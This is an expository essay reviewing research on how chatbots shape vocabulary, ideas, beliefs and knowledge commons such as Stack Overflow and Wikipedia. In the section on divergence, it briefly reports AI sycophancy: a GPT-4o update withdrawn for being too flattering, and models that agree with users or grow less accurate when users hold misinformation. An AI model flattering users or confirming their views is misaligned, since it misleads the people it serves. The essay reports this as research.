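Unlike researchers, who leave reference lists, most people leave no record of what they know. We can infer what they take for granted from the words they use, the ideas that come to them first, the beliefs they don't bother to defend, and their guesses about what everyone else has heard. Chatbots could change some of these without changing others. The farmers in the potato valley might start to describe blight in the same phrases but still disagree about how to fight it. Or each of them might come to believe in early planting without knowing that the others do.

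### Words

Language models overuse certain words, which makes their influence on vocabulary unusually easy to track. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Juzek then measured how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average change of +15.1%. A comparison set of words that the model neither overuses nor underuses became 4.5% less common.

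The size of the rise depends on how many words the list includes, and it drops to 9.9% for the top 50. In Persian, Japanese and Korean, the favoured words became much rarer. The mix of news sites may also have changed over time, and Juzek couldn't check because the data don't record where each sentence came from. News text also can't show whether journalists started using the words themselves or pasted in text that contained them.

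Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing, because speakers can't paste in a model's text. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words that models overuse became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms barely changed. But six of the 20 words became rarer, including "crucial", which fell by a quarter.

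*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger analysis, since extended to 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, so that the trend in their combined use matched the trend for "delve" before ChatGPT's launch. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below. In the meantime, "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models had begun to use it less. Words that attracted less attention, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

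Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy words from each other to a similar degree, but a chatbot talks to millions of people at once.

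Using a different word for something doesn't change what a person knows about it. Vocabulary is useful here mainly for tracing the influence of models. It shows that people can pick up habits from models without noticing, and that they may drop a habit once it becomes conspicuous. It doesn't show that beliefs spread the same way.

### Stories and ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on ideas, which they describe in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to five ideas raised scores for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%.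 Usefulness included such things as how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test beforehand gained most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to up to five ideas moved it 0.72 points closer. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points from least to most typical, so either shift was about a tenth of the whole range. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI while the range of stories shrinks for everyone. The farmers who each consulted the same chatbot before voting were in the same position.

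Later experiments mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 SD, which means a typical AI-assisted piece is closer to the rest than about 63% of unaided pieces are. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the effect was strongest when people had a specific problem to solve, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks like listing uses for a paperclip. Communities also most need a range of proposals when the problem is specific.

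A few of the pooled studies found that people's ideas stayed more alike when they later worked without AI, and others found that essays and artworks made outside the laboratory had also become more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat these results as tentative because so few studies tested them. The overall effect probably occurs because models' ideas are more alike than people's. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found this difference when they gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people.

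Ideas can become more alike while vocabulary becomes more varied, so a study that measures only vocabulary can miss the convergence. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues analysed personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but contained less varied ideas, both within each essay and across applicants. Readers judged the later essays more creative, even when they read many together, apparently because the varied vocabulary impressed them. The trend was strongest among applicants from minority groups. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but three controlled experiments produced the same pattern.

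The convergence partly depends on how people use the tools. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found that suggestions from a varied set of AI characters reduced the convergence but required more computing.

### When sounding alike helps

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) mainly warn against this likeness in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, but they also describe its benefits. People who share a standard language understand each other more easily and spend less effort coordinating. Someone who grew up speaking a stigmatised dialect can send a job application that doesn't reveal it. Writing that contains less personal information is also harder for a government or an advertiser to exploit.

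A large study by Sourati and others shows that the same change can be both helpful and harmful. Three older models rewrote thousands of texts, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The rewriting mostly preserved the meaning but reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50%. Programs that guess an author's personal characteristics were six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. This protects a job applicant's privacy, but it may also hide symptoms from a doctor, since early Alzheimer's disease can show in repetition and missing words, which a chatbot would correct.

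Sourati and colleagues claim more broadly that models narrow perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as style. They expect this to differ from earlier scares, which they trace back to Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. People must still work through what they find in books and search engines, but a model can give them a finished argument.

However, much of their evidence is about models. When researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values a thousand times, its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those typical of rich Western democracies. In another study, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn a classification task with a few exceptions to the rule. Neither result shows that people who use these models come to hold the same values or reason in the same way. The review's evidence for that comes from the creativity experiments,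 experiments with biased writing assistants, and the brain-recording study, whose finding of lingering effects rests on 18 people. The review makes a strong case that models' output is narrow, but a much weaker case that human thought has narrowed. Sourati and colleagues call for long-term studies of memory and reasoning, which don't yet exist.

### Can an assistant change what people believe?

Experiments show that writing with an AI assistant can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side, and it affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended the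 finding to other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) used interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions to study how writing with an AI assistant influences people. Reading and judging the assistant's suggestions took up much of the time people would have spent working out what they thought. They felt fully in control because they could always change the text, and they did not notice the assistant's influence.

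Chatbots that argue openly are more persuasive still. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK discuss political issues with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved their agreement by about 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When that information is accurate, people are persuaded partly because they learn something.

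In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which way the assistant would lean. The results show that a model's leaning can shift its users' beliefs in the same direction. Beliefs across a population would converge only if the models people actually use lean the same way and people discuss the topic with them.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some people's chatbot began to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Some of the people with an unmodified chatbot then had a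 single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their views by 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical vote, the hidden arguments shifted 1% of people and the open conversation shifted 21%.

Forty per cent of the people assigned to the hidden arguments never saw any mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the chatbot's home page. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would still be under 0.06 SD.

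This is reassuring about covert influence on subjects that people rarely raise, but less so about subjects they bring up themselves, as a farmer does when she wants to know how to treat blight. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved views by 0.168 SD.

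### Do the changes last?

Several researchers have followed up with people after they talked with an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this with UK adults who had discussed political statements with GPT-4o. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether a five-minute chat with a bot would make Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans. The bot explained how Republicans think about environmental policy.

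| Study | Effect at the time | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 0.46 SD | About 0.15 SD after a week | A third |
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Not comparable | Measured after a month | 36% to 42% |
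| Costello and colleagues, on conspiracy theories | About 20% less belief | About the same after two months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | 15% |

Conspiracy theories are the exception, plausibly because they contain factual claims that a good rebuttal can settle. In contrast, people keep encountering news and opinions that may change how they feel about a party or policy.

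Effects that fade can still do harm if the conversations continue. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone's view by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. After many months, the total shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. The real shift would probably be smaller, because each conversation would have less left to change. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys found no sign of this build-up, but their participants came across basic income in only two or three conversations on average.

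### Trust in the answers

People are more likely to adopt an answer that they trust. About a third of British adults in a survey that the EBU and BBC cite completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Over half of US adults in a Pew survey that Sourati and colleagues cite think AI will make people less able to think creatively or form meaningful connections. These findings are compatible, because people can worry about AI's effect on society and still trust its answers to everyday questions, such as when a train leaves.

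Survey questions about AI in general may also understate how much people trust the assistant they use every day. Velez and colleagues' participants rated their trust in their own chatbot at 3.27 out of 5 near the start and 3.42 after the first few weeks, above their trust in AI in general. The researchers paid the participants, which may have led them to give higher ratings. None of these surveys measured whether people trust an answer more when it's right, which matters most for accuracy.

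### Could chatbots divide people instead?

Chatbots could also make people's views diverge, if they adapt their answers to each user. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) sets out both predictions. People who rely on a few similar models may drift towards those models' default views. But developers also train models to please users, and agreeing with them is an easy way to do that. A chatbot with a long memory could then confirm each person's opinions for years. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and acknowledged that it could reinforce users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

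Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence for parts of this mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found that people using search powered by a language model looked for confirmation of their political views more than people using ordinary search did, even when the sources were balanced. Jin and colleagues found that models became less accurate when users signalled that they believed misinformation.

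Their evidence on personalised persuasion is less relevant than it looks. Salvi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 personal details about the people it was debating raised the odds of agreement by more than 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. But GPT-4 was trying to change people's minds, so the result shows that personal details make arguments more effective. Such arguments could bring people together as easily as divide them.

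In the experiments on hostility between parties and on conspiracy theories, by contrast, talking to an AI made people less hostile or less attached to a fringe belief. But the researchers had set up those chatbots to challenge people, which a flattering chatbot wouldn't do. So far no study on either side has shown a change in the political beliefs of a whole population. Yang and colleagues describe homogenisation as already happening and fragmentation as something that may follow, which is fair for words and ideas but goes further than the evidence on beliefs.

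Both predictions could come true at once, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, because a model can be moderate on average and still adapt to a user with strong views. An overall measure of diversity might then mislead. Suppose two equally large parties rate a policy from 0 to 100. Their average ratings are 30 and 70, and the standard deviation within each party is 20. The variance of the whole population is the variance within the parties plus the variance between them:

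20² + 20² = 800

Now suppose that chatbots make each party more uniform, with a standard deviation of 10, and push the averages apart to 25 and 75. The variance becomes

10² + 25² = 725

Total diversity has fallen, which looks like convergence, but the parties are further apart and hardly overlap. Researchers would need to measure variation within and between groups separately to detect this.

### What do people think others have heard?

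People hear a chatbot's answer in private, like the villagers in Oaxaca who heard the soap opera at home, so a widely shared answer may still not be common knowledge in the strict sense. But unlike with a CD player, people may assume that a chatbot tells everyone the same thing, so its answer could work like a broadcast even though nobody heard it together. If the chatbot actually varies its answers or tailors them to each user, people will rely on an agreement that doesn't exist. Chloe might be the only one to plant early because she wrongly thought the chatbot had told everyone on the north slope to do so.

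No published study appears to ask chatbot users what they think others have been told. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) comes closest. It examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of writers and their views. People judge others' beliefs partly from their writing, so these distortions could mislead them about public opinion. To study common sense, Whiting and Watts asked people whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most people would, a useful method that *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) applies to models. A statement counts as common sense only if nearly everyone agrees with it and people correctly predict that agreement. If 90% of farmers believed in early planting but only half thought that most others did, the belief would be widespread but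 not common sense.

A survey could adapt those questions to chatbots. Researchers would ask 1,600 people to find out which of two planting dates suits an unfamiliar region. They would assign them at random to four groups of 400, who would respectively ask a chatbot, use a search engine, read a leaflet alone, or watch a broadcast that they knew the rest of the group was watching. Everyone would then answer four questions:

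1. Which date do you think is better?
2. What percentage of your group would agree with you?
3. What percentage of your group do you think received the same advice as you?
4. What percentage of your group expects most of the others to agree with you?

People may answer questions like these carelessly, so the survey should end with a choice that has money at stake. Each person could take £2 for certain, or choose the date they had been advised to use and receive £4 if at least 70% of the group chose the same one. Someone who cares only about the money should gamble if she thinks the chance that enough people will choose her date is above one half. Groups of 400 are large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of people who gamble.

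The researchers would also save every answer the chatbot gave, to compare people's guesses with how many users had actually received the same advice. If 90% had received the same advice but users guessed that only half had, many would take the safe £2 when they could all have had £4. In that case, the valley's farmers would still need their meeting, however good the chatbot was. If only half had received the same advice but users guessed that nearly everyone had, they would gamble on the £4 and lose.

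## Do people still write and maintain the sources that models draw on?

A chatbot can tell a farmer about early planting only because some growers ran a trial and wrote it up. Much of the information in language models comes from unpaid writers on sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Researchers call such sources a knowledge commons because volunteers or the public write and maintain them for everyone. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow and its sister sites supply about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a collection that developers have used to train language models.

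### How a saved visit can cost a contribution

Most people who write for a site like Wikipedia started as readers. A few readers go on to correct a mistake, answer a question or give money. Someone who gets the same information from a chatbot never sees the edit button or the appeal for donations. Taraborelli described the general problem in 2015 as a "paradox of reuse": the more useful a site's content becomes elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it.

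How many contributors a site loses depends on which visitors stop coming. Suppose a growers' forum has 10,000 visitors a month. 9,000 look up one fact and leave, and one in 1,000 of these eventually contributes. The other 1,000 stay and read, and one in 50 contributes. The forum therefore gains 29 contributors a month. If a chatbot draws away 4,000 of the visitors who wanted one fact, the forum loses 40% of its visitors but only four contributors, or about 14%. If it draws away 40% of both kinds of visitor, the forum loses 40% of its contributors.

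Asking a question on a question-and-answer site is also a way of contributing, since the answer stays online for the next person, and it may lead the asker to help others. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Wachs and colleagues gave randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow one or two anonymous upvotes, in an experiment covering 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who got an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the control group. Much of this difference seems to have arisen because upvoted questions were more visible and so more likely to be answered, and people who had received help were readier to give it. The effect is small, but someone who asks a chatbot gets help without meeting the people who might have encouraged them to contribute.

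### The fall in Stack Overflow's questions

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly totals from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The true fall is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and users have had longer to delete the old ones. PPC Land counted 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the same query returned 1,175.

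The decline began long before ChatGPT, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* also dates it to around 2014. Programmers often blame the site's habits, such as quickly closing questions as duplicates and treating beginners harshly. Between the peak and November 2022, the number of questions fell by about 7% a year. If that trend had continued, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, so the old decline would explain only about a quarter of the fall since ChatGPT's release. But the decline might have sped up even without chatbots, because people stop asking once few experts are left to answer.

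Better evidence comes from a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which compared Stack Overflow with its counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. According to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), the study found that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25% lower relative to those sites. Some Russian and Chinese programmers probably used ChatGPT anyway, which would make the measured effect too small. Events within those countries could also have raised or lowered activity on their sites.

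Burtch and colleagues found no comparable drop in programming communities on Reddit, a discussion site whose members have stronger social ties, according to Wachs and colleagues. One explanation is that people go to Reddit partly for the company of others who do the same work, which a chatbot can't replace, while Stack Overflow discouraged chat and concentrated on answers. If that is right, the communities most at risk are those that concentrate on answers, whose archives are also the easiest to reuse.

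### Were the lost questions new?

A forum loses little knowledge when people stop asking repeated questions, but repeats can't account for the whole decline here. Even if every question in September 2026 was new, the site would have lost nothing only if more than 99% of the questions in November 2022 were repeats. If 90% of them were repeats, the site gained about 10,900 new questions in November 2022 and at most 969 in September 2026.

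An early study was more hopeful. Sharma and Li analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. This is a generous definition, since people can attach a new combination of labels to an old problem. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the number of novel questions rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release, which implies a starting level of about 43,000 a month. The site now gets fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind, so the increase can't have lasted.

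Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community said that 64% of developers in its 2026 survey visited less often for simple questions, while some reported asking more advanced ones and checking AI-generated answers on the site. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People may well be asking harder questions, but very few are asking them on Stack Overflow. If one in 30 of the survey's respondents had asked one question each in September, that would account for every question the site received that month.

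The people best able to answer hard questions are leaving as well. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Experts may leave even if they haven't switched to chatbots themselves, because those who enjoy solving other people's problems have less reason to visit when people stop posting them.

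New knowledge about programming may now appear elsewhere. Many software projects run their own forums, and Stack Overflow has launched a test version of a service where AI agents share solutions with one another. But much of it probably goes unpublished, because solutions worked out with a chatbot stay in private conversations. KIberblick points out that a public thread also included a date, objections and notes that a solution no longer worked in a newer version. Five colleagues who each ask a chatbot about the same fault get five slightly different answers, with none of these warnings.

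### Searches that end on Google

Like chatbots, Google's AI Overviews could replace visits to websites, or they could encourage them, because these generated answers above the search results link to the sites they draw on. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. One group of 396 people used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. In both groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure.

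Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid links to other websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of these searches that ended without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Across all searches, the overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 16%.

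In the experiment, people with overviews searched no more than people without them. Agarwal and Sen's updated summary, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, reports that clicks fell by 39.8%, and that visitors who had seen an overview stayed on websites about as long as other visitors and left as quickly. The experiment therefore doesn't support Google's claims that overviews make people search more and send better visitors to websites.

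Removing the overviews did not make people less satisfied with their searches, and they reported finding information just as easily. A questionnaire given two weeks later might not detect a few seconds saved on each search, but the answers showed no sign of a large benefit to weigh against the lost visits. The participants came from a paid survey panel and used Chrome on a desktop computer. People on phones see less of the page at once and may behave differently.

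A third group of 295 people had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and they clicked through to websites much less. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were probably the ones who liked AI Mode most.

Earlier estimates compared searches that produced overviews with searches that didn't. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* cites falls in clicks of 34.5%, from the marketing software company Ahrefs, and 47%, from Pew Research Center. These comparisons could mislead, because Google may tend to show overviews for simple questions, which would have led to fewer clicks anyway. But in the experiment, the same comparison among people who used Google as normal gives a fall of 40%, close to the true effect.

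### Wikipedia's readers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has reported an 8% fall in page views by people. The Digital Bloom contrasts this fall with Wikipedia's position as the source AI Overviews cite most. The cause is uncertain, since readers may also be turning to video, or to search results that answered simple questions long before AI Overviews. The figure also depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from bots, which are now very numerous. Noroozian and colleagues report that web crawlers, many of them collecting text for AI companies, account for 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic.

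Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, which Google made a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. English Wikipedia has many American readers and the German and French editions have few, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare about half a million English articles with the same articles in German, and a similar number with French. In the October 2026 version, search engine visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million fewer visits a month.

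The April version of the same paper put the fall at about 15%. It used fewer articles, counted all page views and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Much of the gap between the two versions probably comes from a choice about arithmetic. In the April data, an average English article went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, and an average article in the other languages went from about 153 to 133. Subtracting views gives

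(1,216 − 1,458) − (133 − 153) = −222

which is 15% of 1,458. Comparing proportions gives

(1,216 ÷ 1,458) ÷ (133 ÷ 153) ≈ 0.96

or a fall of only about 4%. If every edition loses the same share of its readers for some unrelated reason, the largest edition loses the most views, and the first calculation attributes the difference to Google. The October version compares proportions, which makes it more trustworthy.

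Even so, the new figure isn't settled. A further comparison with Japanese gives a fall of 16.5%, though the researchers trust it less because the audiences differ and the data stop before August 2024. The effect also remains distinguishable from zero only if any drift between the editions unrelated to Google was below about 40% of the largest change before the launch for German and 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. The direction of the effect does agree with the field experiment, where random assignment rules out this kind of drift.

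A 5% fall in Wikipedia's search traffic is compatible with a 38% fall in clicks, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and most searches showed no overview. The 5% figure also leaves out any further pages that the missing visitors would have read, and links between articles account for roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

### Wikipedia's editors

Losing readers would eventually reduce the number of editors if some of those readers would have started editing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research in which a larger audience encouraged people to contribute, but they didn't measure editing themselves.

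Lyu and colleagues compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's release, views of the similar articles often fell relative to the others, as we would expect if people were reading ChatGPT's answers instead. Effects on editing have been harder to find, and Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe the existing evidence as "muted" in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*.

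Editors also have to settle disputes, write policies and answer newcomers. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied this coordination work on English Wikipedia over almost 25 years. They estimate that after ChatGPT's release, monthly edits to policy pages dropped by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to discussions of policy dropped by 25%. More newcomers joined the discussions attached to articles. They found almost no lasting change in the trends already under way.

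Part of the sudden drop may come from an older, gradual decline. Policy work had been shrinking relative to article editing for years, but the equation behind the 22% figure assumes that both followed the same underlying trend, so some of the gradual decline would show up as a drop at whatever date the researchers chose. The design also can't detect a fall in article editing, because articles are the baseline. If article edits and policy edits both halved, the estimated effect would be zero.

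Wikipedia's longer history gives more reason for concern. Participation has fallen since its peak around 2007, and in most areas the busiest 1% of editors do a growing share of the work. Editors also move less between writing, discussion and policy than they used to. Wikipedia can run this way for a long time, but it becomes easier to damage, because some kinds of work can go undone if a few dozen people leave. The community was already losing people when chatbots arrived, and in March 2026 English Wikipedia chose to block chatbot-generated text.

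### Korean Wikipedia's translation tool

Korean Wikipedia took the opposite approach and gained a lot of material from it. One of its editors told Song and colleagues that it had roughly a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. It grew mainly by translating from English, which was slow, so a longstanding editor built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate an article while preserving its links, citations and templates. Editors check the translation and publish it under their own names.

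The tool appeared in spring 2025. In its first ten months only 55 editors used it, but they created 7,607 articles with it (about 138 each), or 11.1% of all new articles, and added 27.0% of all new text. Nearly 80% of these editors had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, so the tool mostly made experienced people more productive. There were exceptions, including a newcomer who thought he might have given up without it because he hadn't yet learned Wikipedia's formatting.

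The extra text created work for the people who check it. One editor compared the tool's translation with the English article and Google Translate's version before revising it, while another usually published immediately and planned to review it later. The queue of unreviewed translations grew until editors formed a team to clear it, and one interviewee said 3,366 articles remained. Articles made with WikiVault were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have text removed in the week of their creation than similar new articles made without it. They may have contained more faults, or their creators may have been tidying them up. In February 2026 the community set a daily limit on how often each person could use the tool. The editor who proposed the limit feared that the backlog would otherwise lead to a complete ban on AI.

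WikiVault also carried over English editors' decisions about what matters. One participant thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but didn't match how Malaysians see their country or what Korean readers need to know. Another had to correct Central Asian names that had reached Korean through Russian spellings. Editors often couldn't check the sources, some of which were in libraries that are hard to use from Korea, so they trusted that the English editors had checked them. The tilt towards English that Wright and colleagues found in models' answers can therefore enter an encyclopedia in another language even when a human editor approves the text.

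Thousands of new articles in Korean clearly broaden what Korean readers can read about in their own language. Each translation adds a document and many possible readers to the human knowledge graph, but few new claims. The tool was much less useful for writing about topics that English Wikipedia doesn't cover. When an editor asked it to draft an article on *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew, it relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept as sources, so the editor had to redo the search for sources. Drafts on topics missing from English Wikipedia made up about 1% of the tool's use.

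Editors responded by putting more effort into what the tool couldn't do. One travelled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and local material. The community organised an event for writing about Korean subjects, after some members worried that their encyclopedia would become a mirror of the English one. One participant said a translation alone is now unlikely to win the site's highest quality award. This evidence comes from interviews with ten of the 55 users, so it may leave out people who dislike the tool. The interviews still suggest that a community can keep a tool's benefits if it can see which edits came from the tool and has the authority to set limits.

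### Publishers who depend on visits

Volunteers can keep writing when fewer people read them, at least for a while, but a newspaper that pays its reporters from advertising can't. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that an advertising-funded site that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

The evidence mostly contradicted publishers' earlier complaints about Google. When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, Spanish news sites lost visitors because the service had been sending readers to them. But a finished answer removes the reason to click that a list of headlines gives people. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the best evidence that this difference matters, since it covers all kinds of website, though it doesn't report results for news sites separately.

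The industry's own figures show large declines but are harder to interpret. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that worldwide search traffic fell by 15% in the year to July 2025. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. It also reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Two of those three years came before AI Overviews reached all American users in May 2024. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". Companies have an incentive to blame Google for losses that also have other causes, such as a weak advertising market.

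The loss to public knowledge depends on what these organisations would have published, which traffic figures don't show. Readers lose almost nothing when five of ten websites that rewrite the same press releases close. But if the only reporter covering a town's council loses her job, nobody writes down what happened there, so no chatbot can retrieve it.

Others stop contributing because they object to what companies do with their work. Wachs and colleagues recount that after the photography site Unsplash included members' pictures in a dataset for training AI, those photographers uploaded less and left at higher rates. Some sites stay open to readers but try to keep crawlers out. Noroozian and colleagues warn that the usual method, a file with instructions for crawlers to stay away, is crude because it can exclude researchers and web archives along with AI companies. For example, if a growers'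 association used such a file to protect its bulletins, there might be no archived copy of them years later.

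## Could a narrowing feed on itself?

A loss of contributors or variety could level off and do no further harm. It would be more serious if each loss caused the next until the process ended in knowledge collapse. This could happen because people learn from language models and the models are trained on what people write. Several researchers have modeled this loop mathematically. Their results are not forecasts, but they show which facts about people and machines would determine whether the loop ends in collapse.

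### One error's way round the loop

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that appears in about 20 scientific papers. In 2025, researchers at Queensland University of Technology traced it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software that digitised them apparently read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Decades later the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, perhaps because "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, was mistranslated. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

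The researchers then had several language models continue the start of a passage. GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and some later models did, probably because they had learned it from web pages in their training text. Anyone who asks such a model to polish a paper on bacteria may now publish the phrase again, and later models can learn it from that paper. The evidence that models have put the phrase into papers is circumstantial, because a translation error can produce the same words.

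This error is easy to trace because it is absurd. But if a chatbot gave the wrong year for the growers' bulletin and a hundred web pages copied it, nobody would notice.

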